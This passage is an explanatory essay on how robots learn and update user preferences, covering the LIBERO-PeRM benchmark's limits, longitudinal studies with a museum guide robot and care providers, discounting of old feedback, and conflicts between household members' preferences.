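Every preference in LIBERO-PeRM is fixed, can be put into words, and can be checked by a program. The demonstrations came from a program, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can learn from a human teacher. It also treats "avoid this object" and "speed up" as the same kind of preference, so a high score doesn't show that a robot would prioritize a norm over a personal taste.

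### When people change their minds

A person's preferences may change after the first day. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people use a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum, in three sessions over three weeks. When visitors blocked the way, participants could either ask them to move or press a button to have the robot ask.

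At first the participants explored what the robot could do. Later they increasingly let it speak for them in noisy or crowded places, while handling quieter situations themselves. Earlier research had suggested that people prefer to take over in such cases. Only six people took part, and the robot wasn't learning from them, but a robot that had fixed its reward weights after the first session could have served them badly in the third. Such studies are rare, and Hata and colleagues note that most tests of navigation aids last only a few hours.

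*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a realistic home. The researchers will measure how well the robot performs and how well its teachers predict its performance, but they haven't published results yet.

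A robot that keeps learning has to decide whether a change in a user's habits is permanent. *AdaHome* (2026), which describes a software assistant for smart homes, tests the assistant's ability to do this with artificial sequences of commands. In some sequences, the user departs from a habit once and then returns to it, and the assistant should keep the old preference. In others, the change lasts, and the researchers measure how long the assistant takes to adapt.

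Suppose the coffee cup's owner has given 100 answers in favour of carrying it low and then starts to prefer it high. If the arm counts every answer equally, it needs 100 new ones before the two sides balance. If each new answer reduces the weight of all the older ones by 10%, it needs only seven, but a single unusual day then has much more influence. Discounting also suits tastes better than norms, because if the arm applies the same discount to everything it has learned, a few weeks of answers about height could erase a warning about the laptop that the owner gave once and never expected to repeat.

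### When people in one home disagree

Most research on personalising robots assumes a single user. Suppose Anna likes the cup low, with a weight of −0.5 on height, and Ben likes it high, with a weight of +0.5. A robot that averages their weights gets 0 and ignores height, which suits neither of them. If it treats them as one person, it may attribute their contradictory answers to carelessness and learn less from both.

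For personal tastes, the robot can keep separate weights for each person and use those of whoever ordered the coffee, as long as it can recognise that person. That doesn't work when one action affects two people, because the arm can carry a cup at only one height, whereas a chatbot can give each person a different answer.

Averaging is worse for norms. If the laptop is Ben's, he may put a weight of 4 on distance from it while Anna puts 0, and the average would halve the laptop's protection. Ben's ownership should count for more than Anna's indifference, but the weights don't record who owns what.

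*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes settling conflicts by *gradual argumentation*, in which a program weighs the arguments for and against each option according to their strength. Ownership could be one such argument. The paper contrasts this with leaving the decision to a language model, which might be biased and whose reasoning would be unclear.

LIBERO-PeRM also includes conflicting preferences. When the robot got two at once, it completed 66% of the tasks, compared with 73% when it got them separately, and preference satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%. For each attempt, the researchers counted only the preference the robot had satisfied better, so an arm that always carried the cup at Anna's height would get a perfect score even if Ben kept asking for a different one.
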